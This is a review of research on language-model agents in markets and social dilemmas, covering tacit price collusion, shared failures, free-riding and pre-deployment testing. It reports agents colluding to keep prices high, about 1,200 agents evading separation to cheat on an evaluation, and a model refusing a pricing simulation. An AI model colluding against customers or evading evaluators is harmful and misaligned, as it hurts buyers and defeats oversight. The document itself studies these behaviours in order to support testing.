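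Lee's results also count against similarity between models as the main cause of collusion. On average, markets that mixed models were no less collusive than single-model markets. Only the market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive than the single-model average. Having Gemini in a mixture raised collusion, while having Claude lowered it, even though Claude colluded most with copies of itself. The prediction that AI sellers may keep prices high without an agreement is well supported in simulations, but which models are present seems to matter more than whether they are alike.

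Field data come from older kinds of pricing software. Companies began using language models for pricing too recently to generate much public data, as Keppo and colleagues explain. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose when both stations in a local market adopted the older software, but not when only one did. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Those firms may differ from others in other ways, so the faster growth doesn't establish collusion.

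### Agents that fail together

Similar agents may also make the same mistakes. Suppose two agents check the same contracts and each misses 10% of the errors. Together they miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they miss the same errors, in which case the second check adds nothing.

Using models from different companies may not prevent shared failures. Shadarevian and colleagues found that models of similar strength gave the same answer to the same prompt more often than models from the same company did. Two strong models may agree largely because both are right, so a better test would count only their errors. If two agents made the same errors no more often than expected by chance, this concern would not apply to them.

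Similarity between agents can help when they have a common interest. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), similar models cooperated more in several games, including one where players contribute to a shared fund.

Coordination is harmful when the agents' owners would reject its aim. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate during an evaluation, and many worked together to cheat on it. These agents had a common aim and shared what they knew, so none had to outguess an opponent. The incident is therefore evidence about coordination but provides little evidence about skill under hidden information.

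### When free-riding pays

In a public goods game, players choose how much to give to a shared project. Suppose four players have 100 points each, and the project doubles whatever they give and divides it equally. If everyone gives everything, each ends up with 200. If one player keeps her 100 points while the others give everything, she also gets a quarter of the project's 600 and ends up with 250. If nobody gives, everyone stays at 100.

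In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play a single-round game of this kind 100 times, choosing whether to give or keep their points.

| Models | Gave without reasoning | Gave with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 99 | 93 |

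The models compared in the first three rows differ in more than reasoning. The Claude comparison is the closest to a test of one model with and without thinking, and Claude's cooperation hardly fell with thinking on. Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o work through the decision in steps, and with 15 steps its rate of giving fell from 96% to 33%. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial they included ensuring its self-interest, so the method may have framed the choice as a matter of self-interest.

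Keeping the points earns the most in a single round, so the reasoning models could simply have calculated better. Over repeated rounds, however, keeping them hurt the group. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, as the prediction about stronger agents would suggest. But the more o1 agents a group had, the less the group earned in total.

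In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven copies of a model 20 tokens each per round for 15 rounds. The copies could contribute tokens to a shared fund, which multiplied them by 1.6. They could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, about the same as people in an earlier experiment, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

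The same study also varied the reasoning effort of a single model, o3-mini, and here the trend went the other way.

| o3-mini's effort | Tokens contributed | Payoff per round | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.28 | 43.71 | 0.22 |
| Medium | 11.07 | 41.47 | 0.71 |
| High | 12.57 | 36.95 | 0.88 |

Contributions rose with effort, but payoffs fell, probably because the agents punished one another more. Each punishment costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3. At high effort, the agents earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had if no one had contributed. That result comes from one run, so it is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the claim that more reasoning always means more free-riding.

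Results from 2026 are also mixed. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared thinking and standard versions in three model families. The thinking versions showed more strategic depth in all three, but the effect on cooperation varied. DeepSeek R1 cooperated more than V3, the opposite of Li and Shirado's result. In *CoopEval* (2026), recent models consistently defected in one-off dilemmas whether or not they reasoned. Yet *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt showed a bias towards cooperation.

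Most of these results better fit the narrower prediction that reasoning makes models follow the payoffs more closely. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 responded more to their partner's strategy than models without reasoning did. Unlike those models, they also cooperated every time in the "harmony game", where cooperating brings the higher payoff.

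One result doesn't fit even the narrower prediction. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents lost nothing by helping one another, but o3 often treated what it had as something to bargain with. Its private reasoning included terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times. To test the narrower prediction, researchers could run one model at several thinking budgets in games where free-riding benefits an agent and games where it doesn't. The prediction would fail if extra thinking raised cooperation in both kinds of game or lowered it in both.

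### Would agents behave this way in real markets?

The skills involved seem fairly general, which is the best reason to expect game results to carry over to AI agents' dealings with one another. The ranking of models in GENSTRAT's card games largely held in a simulated market and a negotiation, and the models' general quality doesn't fully explain this.

However, those games give a model a list of legal moves and a score to maximise. A purchasing agent can write anything, approach another supplier or ask its owner for advice, and it may not know what a late delivery would cost, so its performance may depend on things that card games don't test. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market of AI customers and businesses, customers performed almost optimally when search results were accurate, but worse when they had more options to consider.

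More freedom to act could also make collusion easier. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

Reputation and law may make free-riding less of a problem than in the games, since a cheated supplier can refuse further business or go to court. Of the four remedies that *CoopEval* compares, contracts and third-party mediators restored cooperation best. Antitrust law is less helpful against silent collusion because, as Lee notes, it generally requires an agreement. Companies still can't count on avoiding responsibility. "'The model did it' is not compliance," Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice said in 2026, as quoted by Fish and colleagues.

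Training and instructions can change what an agent does, but not always as intended. When Fish and colleagues first tested models as price-setters, Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of three runs, citing ethical concerns. GPT-4 said it would not help a seller collude, yet GPT-4 agents kept prices high. Telling those agents to prefer early profits to later ones should have made price cuts more attractive, but average prices stayed at 1.69. Lee cites another experiment in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but prohibiting it in the prompt did not.

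### What to test before deployment

An organisation should test its agent against varied opponents, not only against copies of itself. Lee's Claude sellers captured most of the monopoly profit when they competed only with one another, but lowered their prices when other models did. The opponents should include copies, stronger and weaker models from other companies, simple programs, and at least one opponent that has practised against the agent. The agent should also play both buyer and seller if it may have to do both. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that behaviour differed considerably between the two roles, and that markets of AI traders came less close to the competitive equilibrium than markets of people.

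The tests should also last long enough for habits and retaliation to matter. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see. Without written reasoning, Llama 4 Scout cooperated 100% of the time in a public goods game with no history, but only about 70% of the time with 80 rounds of history. Llama 3.3 70B stayed at 100%. A short test would have missed the difference. Some tests should also change the agent's partners along the way, because in *CoopEval* repetition increased cooperation much less when partners varied.

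The organisation should record both sides' results. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied markets where sellers know more than buyers. In one set of simulations, consumers traded at almost every opportunity and earned between 4.9 and 6.4 per period, while sellers lost money on average under two of the four sets of market rules. A company that looked only at its buying agent's results would call this a success, but real suppliers who were losing money would soon stop selling.

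When two pricing agents collude, both earn good profits at their customers' expense, so a test has to compare their prices with a competitive benchmark. The test should use the exact instructions and thinking budget planned for deployment, because a few words about undercutting were enough to change the prices GPT-4 charged.
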